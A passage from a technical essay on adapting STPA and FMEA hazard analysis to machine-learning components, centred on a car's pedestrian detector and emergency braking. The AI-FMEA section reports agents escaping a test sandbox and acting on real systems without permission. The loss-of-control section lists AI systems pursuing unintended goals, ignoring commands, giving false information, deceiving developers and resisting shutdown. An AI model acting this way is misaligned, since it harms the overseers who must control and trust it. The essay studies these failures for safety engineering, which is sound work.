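The retraining team can also have a wrong process model. Suppose a new version of the detector misses 1% of people by day, down from 2%, but 15% at dusk, up from 10%. If 95% of the people in the test set appear in daylight, the overall miss rate falls from 2.4% to 1.7%. The team sees an improvement and releases the new version, although it is more dangerous at dusk.

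Feedback can also arrive too late. Suppose the tracker ignores a person until the detector has found her in three images in a row, as a precaution against ghost braking. At ten images a second, this adds a delay of at least 0.2 seconds after the first detection, and a car at 72 km/h travels 4 metres in that time. If the detector misses her in every third image, the tracker never reports her to the brake controller, even though the detector finds her in two-thirds of the images and the tracker follows its rule exactly.

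A controller can misinterpret correct information. In the handbook's main example, a computer brakes an aircraft after landing. As the anti-skid function briefly releases and grips the wheels, their measured speed can momentarily reach zero. The computer may then stop braking because its process model wrongly shows that the aircraft has stopped.

The control algorithm may be flawed. If the engineers tuned the brake controller's fixed time threshold on dry roads, the command will come too late on wet roads, even with a perfect detector. An algorithm can also become inadequate as conditions change. A threshold that suited one version of the detector may not suit a version that detects people slightly later.

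Finally, the car may not stop even when the brake controller issues the right command at the right time. The hydraulic pressure may be too low, or the tyres may slide on ice. If the car's design gives priority to the accelerator, a driver who presses it in a panic could cancel the braking. Some of these causes are ordinary failures that would have a row in an FMEA. Leveson and Thomas advise against listing them as bare items such as "sensor failure", because the list would cover only single failures, as an FMEA does, and would hide how several causes can combine.

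The engineers use the scenarios to change the design and write tests. Each scenario is linked to a UCA, each UCA to a hazard and each hazard to a loss, so the engineers can trace a requirement such as "test every new version at dusk" back to the injury it should prevent.

### Can engineers do without probabilities?

STPA produces a long list of ways harm can occur but, as Rismani and colleagues note, it does not focus on how likely they are. A team with 200 scenarios and three months may therefore struggle to decide which to address first. The lack of probabilities is also a problem in industries that set numerical safety targets. For example, Leveson and Thomas quote an aviation requirement that limits the loss of all wheel braking during landing or a rejected take-off to fewer than five times in ten million flights.

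The team can rank the losses and give priority to the scenarios that lead to the worst ones. This does not help in the braking example, because H-1 and H-2 both lead to death or serious injury. Engineers have proposed other ways to rank STPA's results, but the basic method does not include any.

Leveson and Thomas reply that the missing numbers would mostly be guesses. The maker of one lithium-ion aircraft battery determined that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. A low estimate can also lead engineers to stop considering a real danger. In the 1970s, engineers at one chemical company judged that a catalyst was inert and could not contribute to an accident. Its composition and manufacture changed over the years, and it was involved in two explosions at the company's plants. The designers of a later plant still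 ignored the catalyst in their risk assessment, and that plant also had a serious accident.

Thomas's more basic objection is that a requirement is either flawed or it isn't, so a 5% probability that it is flawed only describes the engineers' ignorance. He thinks engineers should look for flaws and fix the ones they find, and should design out a bad worst case whatever its likelihood.

This argument is convincing for the tracker's three-image rule and the fixed braking threshold, because once the team has found these flaws, correcting them takes less effort than estimating how often they matter. But it goes too far as a general rule. A team that can't investigate everything has to decide where to look first, and a rough estimate of its own ignorance may be a reasonable guide.

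It is weakest for the detector. Engineers can't simply fix a known tendency to miss people at dusk. Retraining may reduce it, but some misses will remain. The team can measure how often they occur, whereas an ordinary design error has no comparable rate to measure. If the detector finds all of 3,000 people in a test, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000, provided that the 3,000 encounters are independent and resemble those on the road.

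But a measured rate can mislead if misses are wrongly treated as independent. Suppose the detector misses people in 7% of images. If ten consecutive images show the same coat against the same hedge, the misses are not independent, and the chance of missing the person in all ten could be close to 7%. Assuming independence would give 0.07 to the power of 10, or about three in a trillion. Thomas makes the same criticism of calculations for the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers believed that the main and backup O-rings were independent until cold weather affected both.

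The miss rate also holds only for the conditions of the test. Leveson and Thomas recommend in the handbook that designers record their assumptions and check in service that they still hold. Their example is an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose designers assumed a maximum traffic density of 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile. Although this advice was not written with machine learning in mind, the retraining team could likewise record and check its miss rate and the share of driving done at dusk, on which that rate depends.

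Engineers need numbers for some decisions about a learned component, such as what confidence score a detection must reach before the car acts on it. Suppose that at one setting the detector misses 4% of pedestrians and causes one false stop every 100,000 km, while at a lower setting it misses 2% and causes five false stops over the same distance. Both settings leave some missed pedestrians and some false stops, so an STPA would list the same two UCAs for either. To choose between them, the team has to know the error rates and judge how much harm each kind of error does.

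## How has FMEA been adapted to machine-learning components and their development?

An FMEA team has to list possible failures before it can rate how often they happen, but a neural network has no parts that are useful for making this list. Engineers have two alternatives. They can treat the trained network as a black box and list the kinds of wrong output it can produce, or they can list what can go wrong at each step of the network's development, from the first data request to reports from the road.

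### Failure modes from wrong outputs

In 2019, Salay and colleagues published CFMEA, an FMEA for classifiers. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it as a way to identify failure modes and risk levels in a self-driving system's perception models.

A classifier assigns each input to a class, so its failure modes are the ways it can mistake one class for another. If the pedestrian detector had to distinguish pedestrians, cyclists and empty road, it could mistake each of the three for either of the others, which makes six failure modes. With ten classes there would be 90. The team then traces the effects of each mistake through the tracker and the brake controller to the car. This separates mistakes that an overall accuracy figure would count equally. If the car brakes the same way for cyclists and pedestrians, confusing the two may change very little, but mistaking a pedestrian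 for empty road can kill the pedestrian.

A detector also has to locate what it finds, which adds more kinds of wrong output. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) is not about FMEA, but its list of failures would suit one. The list includes obstacles that the car misses, "ghost" obstacles that don't exist, and obstacles with the wrong size, direction or speed. For the braking example, a similar list could look like this:

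| Wrong output | What happens next | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| No box around a person | The tracker has nobody to report | It does not brake |
| A box where there is nobody | The tracker reports a person in the road | It brakes hard without need |
| A box in the wrong place | The tracker puts the person on the pavement | It brakes late or not at all |
| A box that comes and goes | The tracker keeps starting its count again | It brakes late or not at all |

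The researchers put failures like these into 100 simulated driving scenarios and had an algorithm estimate the risk in each. Some failures lasted the full 20 seconds of a scenario, while others were intermittent, lasting at least a second each time. A car at 72 km/h travels 20 metres in one second. A failure that long can be serious if someone is crossing the road, but harmless if the road is empty. Each row in an FMEA worksheet has only one severity score, so the team has to score the worst case or write separate rows for different scenes.

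### Hazards without a failure

A list of wrong outputs leaves out the hazards that arise when the output is correct. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) covers hazards from both wrong and correct outputs. A hazard contribution mode is a way a learned component's output can lead the whole system into a hazardous state, whether or not the component has failed.

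Engineers measure the error in each output against a reference, such as the true position of a lane marking, and compare it with three limits. An output within the tightest limit is accurate. An output outside that limit may still be within the second, which is the requirement, but if it isn't, the component has failed. The third limit is a separate safety threshold, which engineers derive from what the whole system needs.

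Suppose a lane-keeping component's requirement allows errors of up to 30 cm, but on a narrow road an error of more than 20 cm takes the car over the line. An error of 25 cm then meets the requirement but creates a hazard. An FMEA team that looks only for failures would leave it out of the analysis.

Smith and colleagues divide hazardous outputs into four modes. An output is either accurate or has an error, and it is either expected, meaning that it matches what the developers saw or anticipated during validation, or unexpected. These are their examples, slightly simplified:

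| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A car correctly measures its distance from a lane marking, but roadworkers have removed that marking and it no longer applies | Sensor errors make the edges of the lane seem farther away than they are |
| Unexpected | A drone avoids a head-on collision by banking left, which earned it a reward in training, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right | A detector with good average scores misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

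The lane-marking example is the hardest to find with an ordinary FMEA, because the measured distance is correct and would pass an accuracy test. The training data didn't include removed or temporary markings. A component can also fail without creating a hazard, as when a detector misses someone behind a crash barrier. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest using their modes alongside FMEA.

The distinction between expected and unexpected failure modes mostly affects the choice of remedy. For expected modes, they recommend prevention, such as adding known dangerous conditions to the training and test data or penalising dangerous outputs during training. For unexpected modes, they rely more on protection at runtime, such as a monitor that overrides an output or a second component of a different design.

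A failure mode is no longer unexpected once somebody has thought of it. A team that writes "dark coat, dark background" in its worksheet, for example, can collect images of dark coats. The unexpected half of the table is therefore more useful as a reason to add a monitor than as a list for the team to fill in. Smith and colleagues don't claim that their modes are complete, and they leave interactions with other components out of scope.

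### Development as a production line

To find out why the dark coats were missing from the training data, engineers have to look at how the team developed the detector. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues apply a process FMEA to this work in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. Five of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and Seifert works at TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company. In the slides for their talk of the same name (2025), they treat the model as an output of the process, much as a car door is the output of a factory line.

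They divide the process into eleven steps and list at least three possible failures for each. Here is one from each step:

| Step | Possible failure | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The team asks for too little data | Define the problem and the goal clearly |
| 2. Collect data | The data arrive late and show the wrong season | Specify the season, place and time of day |
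| 3. Ingest data | Gaps or mistakes arise as the data come in | Automate the import |
| 4. Validate data | Nobody notices outliers or duplicates | Check for them automatically |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces a bias | Use a standard cleaning procedure |
| 6. Train model | The model fits its training data too closely | Test it on different subsets of the data |
| 7. Tune model | Irrelevant inputs make the model less accurate | Remove them |
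| 8. Analyze model | The team relies on a single measure | Use several |
| 9. Deploy model | The team can't undo a bad release | Keep a way to restore an earlier version |
| 10. Validate model | The test data don't represent real use | Test in the real world |
| 11. Analyze model feedback | Performance gets worse unnoticed | Monitor for changes in the data |

In a design FMEA, "too few dusk scenes in the training data" is a single cause. With the eleven steps, the team can identify the mistake behind it more precisely. Perhaps nobody asked for dusk scenes, or somebody asked in December and got scenes recorded in June, when dusk falls late and people wear lighter clothes. Or the test data may have had the same gap, so nobody noticed. These mistakes have different remedies, and different people probably have to fix them.

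Schmitt and colleagues also provide a template that anyone can download from GitHub. The columns for the pipeline step, the failure mode, its causes, and the best practice or control are already filled in. The team using it adds the severity, occurrence and detection scores, the RPN, the effect on the larger system, and the actions and their owners.

Guide words help the team think of causes. For example, when the failure mode is insufficient preprocessing, "missing" leads the team to poor handling of missing values, "incorrect" to wrong scaling, and "too little" to inadequate feature engineering (turning raw data into useful inputs for the model).

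Some of the suggested controls don't match the failures very well. For inadequate feature engineering, the control is to document every transformation, which makes the mistake easier to find later but doesn't prevent it. For a badly chosen algorithm, it is to optimise the algorithm's settings, which won't help much if another algorithm was needed. The order of the steps is also odd, because deployment comes before validation. A team that followed this order literally for a braking system would release it to the public before validating it, although a control in step 9 does require the model to meet performance thresholds before release.

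Schmitt and colleagues say that machine-learning experts already know most of these controls but usually apply them only after performance has dropped. The template could help a team consider them earlier. It is unclear whether it does, because the paper doesn't describe using the method on a real model and leaves a proof of concept to future work. TÜV Rheinland's involvement isn't an independent test, since its engineer helped write the method.

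### From models to agents

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose an "AI-FMEA" that covers AI agents as well as ordinary models. The pedestrian detector only passes information to other parts of the car, whereas an agent also acts, for example by running software tools, changing files or sending messages, and may keep a memory from one task to the next.

One adaptation of FMEA sorts failures into four levels. At level 1, a technical component fails, such as when a model makes a wrong prediction. At level 2, an agent's working loop fails because the agent picks the wrong tool, relies on an outdated memory or doesn't stop when it should. Level 3 covers conduct, such as an action nobody authorised. Level 4 covers networks of agents and how people govern them.

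One incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity tests in which agents escaped their test environment. An agent found a route to the outside network (level 1), continued past the limits of the test (level 2) and affected real systems without permission (level 3). The incident also exposed weak oversight of the test environment (level 4).

Their table has twelve failure modes, with causes, warning signs and controls for each. Here are five of them, in shortened form:

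| Failure mode | Level | Typical causes | Warning signs | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 1 | New users, sensors or policies | More errors on a fixed set of check cases | Monitoring; targeted re-evaluation |
| Poisoned or outdated memory | 2 | Old or conflicting entries stay in memory | The same unsupported claim keeps returning | Filter new entries; let old ones expire |
| Unsafe action | 2–3 | Ambiguous instructions; too many permissions | An attempt to run a destructive command | Minimal permissions; an independent check before the action |
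| Information lost between agents | 4 | Agents summarise each other's work | Critical facts are missing after a handoff | Structured messages with source excerpts; fewer handoffs |
| Escape from a test environment | 3–4 | Reduced safeguards; unintended network access | Traffic across the boundary | A list of permitted destinations; automatic isolation |

Pan and colleagues recommend giving agents written procedures like those for a junior employee, covering permitted tools, forbidden actions and when to ask for help. They also recommend that a separate program, which the agent cannot switch off, check each action against the agent's permissions, because they don't think instructions or training are enough to enforce the procedures.

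Adding agents may not make a system more reliable. In a chain, each agent may drop details as it summarises the previous agent's work. If one agent coordinates the rest, the whole group depends on it. If the agents run on the same model, they tend to fail together, so a second agent is a weak check on the first.

The AI-FMEA also includes cases where no part seems to have failed. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it. An analyst who examined each part separately might find nothing wrong.

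The table has no severity, occurrence or detection scores, so a team can use it to find failures but not to rank them. Pan and colleagues elsewhere estimate risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity, and warn that a few catastrophic failures can dominate the average. Their three case studies cover road tests of self-driving cars, an image classifier under attack, and simulated perception errors, but no tool-using agents. Pan and colleagues also note that most of the agent research they draw on consists of preprints that use simulated tasks or faults the researchers made up.

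### What should an occurrence score count?

Schmitt and colleagues leave the occurrence score unchanged from ordinary process FMEA, but its meaning changes when the product is software. A factory worker who mounts one camera in 10,000 at the wrong angle causes a fault in one car in 10,000, while a training run without dusk scenes causes a fault in every car that gets the new version.

Suppose this happens in one training run out of ten. The 10% describes the retraining team's process, but the driver and the pedestrian need to know how often the detector misses someone. The team could reasonably enter either figure in the occurrence column, so it has to record which one it chose.

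*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) bases the score on how often a failure happens. The scale runs from failures that happen less than 0.01% of the time to those that happen more than 5% of the time, which it labels inevitable. SMIRK's network could miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and still meet its requirement, but that failure rate would get the worst possible score on this scale.

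Such a percentage varies with driving conditions, so the team could write separate rows for day and dusk. But with four levels of light, three kinds of weather and three kinds of clothing, "misses a pedestrian" alone would need 36 rows, and the team would have very few test images for some of them.

Pan and colleagues propose measuring rates and recording the exposure behind them, such as miles driven or tasks attempted. They illustrate this with California reports of test cars leaving autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo reported more of these events than Zoox, 224 compared with 58, but Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per 1,000 miles compared with Waymo's 0.083. These rates don't directly compare the companies' safety, because the companies may have driven on different routes and leaving autonomous mode is not a crash.

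### Can the tests catch a confident mistake?

The medical FMEA gives one error a detection score of 10 because users have little chance of noticing it, and another a 3 because the model's output would probably look wrong. A missed pedestrian is like the first error. The detector draws no box, so there is no strange-looking output or low confidence score for anyone to notice.

Testing before release may not help if the test data have the same gaps as the training data. If the team collected both on the same daytime drives, the shortage of dusk scenes causes the misses and also keeps the tests from revealing them, so a high occurrence score should come with a high detection score. An FMEA team scores the two separately and could easily overlook the connection. Schmitt and colleagues list this problem under model validation and recommend an independent data set.

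For overconfident models, Pan and colleagues recommend calibration, which means adjusting the confidence scores until they match how often the model is right. The scores match only on average, so the model can still be overconfident in some conditions. Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes with 90% confidence and 900 of them contain a person, so that score is perfectly calibrated. If 950 of the boxes came from daylight and 50 from dusk, the detector could be right about 874 of the daylight boxes (92%) but only 26 of the dusk boxes (52%).

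They also suggest that an uncertain model should abstain or hand over to a person. This works better for an assistant that drafts reports than for a car three seconds from a collision, and it can't help when the model is confident but wrong.

Smith and colleagues would add a second component of a different design and check whether the two disagree. In the braking example, the radar might find an object where the detector has drawn no box. The car could then slow down, but it would also slow down for signs and guardrails that the detector had correctly ignored. A second component also doesn't help much when an accurate output is the problem, since two sensors could agree on the distance to a lane marking that no longer applies.

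None of these answers lets the team choose reliably between a detection score of 6 and one of 9. The medical FMEA describes its scores as subjective because good data are often missing.

### Does retraining void the worksheet?

After retraining, the worksheet's failure modes and severity scores are still valid, because the new detector can miss people in the same general ways as the old one and hitting someone is just as severe. But the team has to redo the detector's occurrence and detection scores. Rows about the development process last longer, because they remain valid as long as the team requests, checks and cleans its data in the same way.

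Schmitt and colleagues limit the problem by advising teams not to let a model keep learning while it is in use. They also want teams to be able to restore an earlier version whose limitations they know, which works best if the team has kept that version's worksheet. When something goes wrong on the road, the team can go back through the template to find the step that was handled badly, then update the template. They give no rule for which scores to redo after an ordinary retraining.

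Pan and colleagues are stricter. They want evidence for the exact version in use, and consider it out of date once the model, its data or its tools change. The team should then retest whatever the change affected, which could be nearly everything in a neural network because its weights are shared.

The scores can also go out of date even if the model isn't retrained, as new vehicles, clothes and road layouts appear. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* cites an older classification in which a gradual, partial failure like this is a "degraded failure". The team may not notice the failure unless it keeps testing the same version of the model on recent images.

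Pan and colleagues treat each retraining as a repair and compare the failure rate before and after. This is sensible but can take a lot of data. In the California reports, Waymo's rate fell by about 2% a month. The fall looked weakly significant when they treated the events as independent, but the number of events varied more from month to month than that assumption allows. After they corrected for this, they could no longer distinguish the trend from zero, even with 224 events over two years. A team that releases a new detector every few months may replace each one before the road data can show whether retraining helped.

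## How has STPA been adapted to systems that contain learned controllers?

In the last step of STPA, analysts explain an unsafe control action by examining the controller's rules and its model of its surroundings. Engineers can't read either one in a trained network. So far in the braking example, this problem has affected only the detector, because the brake controller uses a fixed threshold that engineers can look up. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the detector, tracker and brake controller with a single learned controller, a network that receives camera images and the car's speed and outputs a braking command.

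The first three steps of STPA hardly change. The losses and hazards are the same, and the network can still fail to command full braking while the car is closing on a pedestrian. Explaining why it would fail is harder. If the old car didn't brake for a woman crossing at dusk, engineers could check whether the tracker had reported her. If it hadn't, the brake controller's process model was wrong. Otherwise, the threshold may have been too short. The new network has no tracker report or threshold to check, so the engineers can't tell whether it missed her or responded as though she were farther away. More dusk scenes in training might help in the first case, and a heavier training penalty for late braking might help in the second.

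In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues divide a process model into four parts: the controller's goal, the actions available to it, the information it receives in real time, and its broader understanding of the process it controls. Engineers know the braking network's available commands and inputs. They also know which goal they trained it for, but they can't be sure it learned that goal, and they can't inspect its understanding of the road.

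### Adding the development process and the layers

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, first surveyed how researchers applied STPA to systems with learned parts. They searched titles and abstracts, found 144 papers, and kept 31, which were published between 2015 and 2023. About a third of the 31 concerned road vehicles. In 17, the researchers modified STPA, usually by combining it with another technique, such as fault tree analysis, or by extending it to security or privacy.

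Only two of the 31 papers modelled the system's development as well as its operation. None of the 31 divided components into smaller parts in the control structure, so a neural network was always a single box. Qi and colleagues consider both to be gaps, because the root cause of a network's mistake may lie in its data, training or architecture.

Their own version, DeepSTPA, extends the control structure in two directions. It adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, with the developers as controllers. It also opens up the network and draws its layers as separate boxes. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) had already <br>

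divided networks into layers for HAZOP, an older method in which analysts apply guide words such as "more" or "late" to each part of a design, and *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* names STPA as a next step.

Qi and colleagues demonstrate DeepSTPA on an emergency-braking system trained by reinforcement learning. The program learns by acting in a simulator and receiving a numerical reward for good results, so the developers prepare simulated scenarios and a reward function instead of a labelled data set. The braking system uses a deep Q-network, which estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the total future reward the car can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. The car takes the available action with the highest estimate.

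To take an invented case, suppose braking for a pedestrian is really worth −2 and not braking is worth −50, because the reward function penalises collisions. If the network estimates −6 for braking and −5 for not braking, the car doesn't brake. The analysis lists such an error as an unsafe control action, along with four others:

| Where it arises | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Preparing the simulator | The developer designs an incomplete reward function, for example by leaving out a secondary goal |
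| Training | The developer chooses the wrong training settings |
| Operation | The braking component does not give the correct signal |
| A convolutional layer, which extracts features from the input | The layer examines patches that are too large, or moves too far between them, and so extracts too little information |
| The output layer | The estimated value of an action differs from its true value |

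Under Leveson and Thomas's definition, the two entries for layers belong in the loss scenarios rather than among the unsafe control actions, because they are possible causes of the missing or incorrect braking signal. Without this distinction, a reader comparing the methods can mistake several descriptions of one missed braking command for several new hazards.

The entries for developers fit the definition better, although they still need a context. Qi and colleagues write that the original STPA cannot identify them without a model of the development process, but it does allow analysts to include that process, as with the retraining team in the braking example. Their survey shows that analysts seldom do so, which makes DeepSTPA a useful reminder.

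For their comparison, they took an earlier STPA of emergency braking as the baseline and rated both methods:

| Attribute | STPA | DeepSTPA |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards identified | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Causes identified | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Types of cause | Hardware, software | Hardware, software, ML model |
| Phase covered | Operation | Development and operation |
| Time and cost | Low | High |
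| Difficulty | Low | High |

The researchers were judging their own method, and they gave no counts of hazards or hours of work. The baseline came from a different team and covered a basic loop of sensors, controller and actuators, while the DeepSTPA analysis covered a learned agent from another paper. The comparison therefore shows that a larger diagram has more places to look for problems, but not how much of the difference comes from the method rather than from the analysts or the system they chose.

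### Has modelling the layers found causes that tests would miss?

Qi and colleagues identify ways in which a layer could cause a wrong braking signal, but they report no experiment that tested whether the braking network had any of these problems.

Engineers could find some of the problems without running the network. Developers choose the patch size and the distance between patches before training, so another engineer can review these numbers like any other design decision. But a diagram with a box for each layer doesn't show what the layer has learned, such as a tendency to miss dark coats.

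The layer diagram could still suggest a useful test. A distant pedestrian covers only a few pixels, so an engineer might suspect that the first layer moves too far between patches. To check, she could train a second network with smaller steps and compare how often each network misses distant pedestrians.

The proposed remedies are also rather general. To reduce errors in the estimated rewards, Qi and colleagues recommend more varied training data, a better balance between trying new actions and repeating successful ones, extra reward signals, and "experience replay", in which the network trains again on stored experiences. The training stage they describe already includes a store for these experiences, so recommending replay adds little. They note that a fuller list of causes would need specialists in reinforcement learning.

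### Looking for causes around the network

Rismani and colleagues leave the network closed and examine the people and processes around it. They call their guideline PHASE, for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems. They first posted it in 2024 and have since revised it. It is based on three case studies:

- a linear-regression model that warns doctors in the Netherlands of late-onset sepsis in premature babies
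- a reinforcement-learning agent, under development in Canada, that sets insulin doses in an artificial pancreas
- image generators that artists use to make storyboards

The lead author carried out the analyses, with help from people who knew the systems. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants. She divided each case into three parts and drew a control diagram for each part, nine in all. The sepsis case, for example, has 9 unsafe control actions in data collection, 12 in model development and 12 in clinical use.

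In the first step of STPA, PHASE widens the list of losses beyond deaths and injuries to include poor performance and social harms such as a loss of privacy or creativity. Analysts also draw the system boundary around a development process or a use of the model rather than the model itself, because developers control the data and the design but have limited control over what the model learns.

In the second step, the analysts allow for components whose role changes with the circumstances. If doctors are free to ignore the sepsis alarm, they are at the top of the diagram and the alarm is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm system is above them and the alarm becomes a control action. A false alarm is then harder to stop, even though the software is the same.

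The four types of unsafe control action needed little change. Rismani and colleagues found that the causes they looked for in the fourth step, including missing feedback, wrong process models and broken equipment, mostly still applied. They add scenarios in which a model is retrained, updated or used more widely faster than its safeguards are adapted. They present these scenarios as unique to AI, which seems too strong. The STPA handbook already covers control algorithms that become inadequate as a system changes, although retraining does make such changes more frequent.

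The insulin case applies this approach to an opaque controller, an agent that tells a pump how much insulin to deliver and when, while a sensor reports the patient's glucose level. The analysts found 17 unsafe control actions, such as setting too large a dose, and seven loss scenarios. Five of the scenarios concern the sensor, the pump or the tubing. The other two are poor design or training of the algorithm and a badly designed reward function, and none of the seven describes what happens inside the network.

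A separate analysis of the agent's design treats the developer as the controller and suggests possible causes for the last two scenarios. The reward function might favour a quick fall in glucose over the patient's long-term health, or the simulated patients might leave out some groups of people. Developers can act on either explanation, by changing the reward function or adding patients to the simulator, even if they can't interpret the network.

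But they may not have found the whole cause. In one passage, Rismani and colleagues describe the agent's reward model as its control algorithm. This can be misleading once the network has finished training, because the trained network determines the dose, while the reward function records what the developers wanted. Two networks could earn the same reward in the simulator and still give different doses to a patient unlike any in it. An analyst who found no fault with the reward function would therefore not know how the network would treat that patient.

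The method is more convincing when the cause lies outside the network. In the diagram for the insulin agent, the glucose sensor provides the only direct feedback from the patient to the agent or the pump, so a patient who feels faint while the sensor reads normally has no way to tell the agent. In the sepsis case, a baby could be harmed even if the model passed an accuracy test, because a doctor might trust a wrong alert or misread a correct one. In the image-generator case, the team choosing the filters received no feedback from the classifier that checks the finished images.

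Rismani and colleagues also treat a model that people can't interpret as a hazard in its own right. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) does the same when it applies STPA to algorithms used by public bodies, and gives the loss of a citizen's benefits as an example. Listing opacity as a hazard ensures that somebody records the problem, but opacity doesn't fit the definition well. A hazard is supposed to be a state that engineers can prevent, and a large network is always opaque. It may be more useful to list opacity as a cause, for example of a caseworker failing to notice a wrong decision.

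PHASE has other limits, and its creators acknowledge several of them. Its three cases can't represent all kinds of AI, and another analyst might choose different losses or boundaries. Describing everything as control and feedback can miss collaboration and social influence between people. The clinical part of the sepsis study is partly hypothetical, because the model was running in the background and doctors weren't using its results. Rismani and colleagues checked their hazards against the literature and with experts, but not against a record of what later went wrong.

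### When an AI system is also under control

An AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process. A braking network, for example, controls the brakes, but the driver can intervene and the retraining team can replace the network. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) calls this a dual role. The paper analyses only systems in which people control a process that contains AI. It leaves to later work automated AI controllers and people who use AI to help them control something else.

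They go around the control loop and ask how an AI system could make each part inadequate:

| Part of the loop | General factors |
|---|---|
| The human controller's rules | Safety limits are missing or out of date; people depend on the system too much to switch it off; they react too slowly |
| The human controller's process model | People misjudge the system's goals or abilities, or don't notice that an update or new surroundings have changed its behaviour |
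| The AI system under control | It pursues only some of the intended goals, or different ones, and doesn't carry out commands that conflict with them |
| Commands and feedback | Messages are late, missing or wrong; the system gives people false information |

This moves the problem of the process model from the network to the people in charge of it. Analysts can ask what the driver believes about the network without having to interpret the network itself. If her car has braked for every pedestrian it met in a year of daylight driving, she may reasonably believe that it brakes for pedestrians, and so rely at dusk on an ability the network doesn't have. The engineers could correct her process model with a warning or switch the system off in conditions where it performs poorly.

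Barrett and colleagues test their list on an imaginary AI agent that monitors chat messages for bomb threats. Its human controllers sample both the messages it flags and those it doesn't, and compare its results with other intelligence. In one scenario, they add a keyword to catch more threats, but the change affects how the agent handles other messages and makes it less accurate overall. The controllers' process model is wrong because they expect a small correction to have a small effect.

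The list doesn't cover every factor, and much of it, such as deceiving developers or resisting being switched off, doesn't apply to an emergency-braking network. Barrett and colleagues describe the list as preliminary, and they didn't compare it with one produced by another method. Other papers apply STPA to similar problems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to the most capable AI systems, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other methods to study a coding agent used inside an AI company.

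### Finding loss scenarios by experiment

If engineers can't read a controller's rules, they can put it in many situations and record what it does. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) bases its version of STPA on this idea. It applies the method to a simulated drone that carries a package through a forest. The drone's policy, the rule that turns each observation into an action, was trained by reinforcement learning.

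The analysis of a delivery drone begins like any other STPA, with losses, hazards and constraints. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres per second and deliver the package within 0.5 metres of the target. One hazard is that the drone comes closer to an obstacle than the minimum separation.

They divide the mission into three phases rather than drawing a control structure. The phases are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They train the policy on the whole mission, so that it can learn behaviour that spans several phases, using 20 million time steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They then test each phase separately.

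To look for loss scenarios, they change the conditions one level at a time. Their plan includes sensor noise, a partly blocked view, sensor delays of up to five frames, slow or noisy actuators, wind, fog and moving obstacles. Engineers could test the braking network similarly, where a five-frame delay would make the car react half a second late.

The published results cover only wind and the arrangement of trees during obstacle avoidance. In each test, the drone starts at a fixed distance from the obstacle and has to reach the same distance on the other side. The researchers recorded 20 flights per test:

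| Obstacle | Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | None | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees close together | None | 90% |

The policy performs badly in strong wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or, in wind, sometimes too strong. They conclude that the training included too little disturbance and add training stages with 3 million time steps at each wind level.

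They also change the reward function because the drone often flew too close to trees. For testing the obstacle-avoidance phase, they had used this penalty:

Penalty = −5 × (*d*<sub>min</sub> − *d*) / *d*<sub>min</sub>

Here *d* is the distance to the obstacle and *d*<sub>min</sub> is the 0.25-metre minimum. A drone 0.10 metres from a tree gets a penalty of −5 × 0.15 / 0.25 = −3. Senczyszyn and colleagues don't report whether the retrained drone did better, so the study doesn't show that the method makes a policy safer.

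It is hard to accept the paper's conclusion that the first policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. Even with one tree and no wind, where its success rate was 100%, the drone broke the minimum separation, which the paper itself defines as the hazard. In wind of 4.5 metres per second, one flight in 20 also failed.

Twenty flights are too few to establish that a condition is safe. Even if all 20 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. With one failure, it could be as high as about 22%. More flights would narrow these ranges, but the number needed grows quickly when conditions are combined. Eight kinds of disturbance at five levels each give 390,625 combinations, and testing each one 20 times would take about 7.8 million flights. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose concentrating on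 the most important combinations, which saves time but could miss a rare dangerous one.

The method can't guarantee finding every loss scenario, and a simulator may leave out problems that occur in real flight. Experts still have to choose the phases by hand. The tests can show that failures correlate with certain conditions, but they give only limited insight into how the network produces those failures.

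### What is left of STPA without the control structure?

RL-STPA keeps STPA's losses, hazards and constraints, and these affected the results. If the analysts had measured only whether the drone got past the tree, it would have had a perfect score in calm air. They had named minimum separation as a constraint, so they also measured the distance and found the violations. STPA's main contribution in this study was to help them choose what to measure. Varying the wind speed is an ordinary way to test a policy, and the researchers don't compare their findings with those of a standard evaluation.

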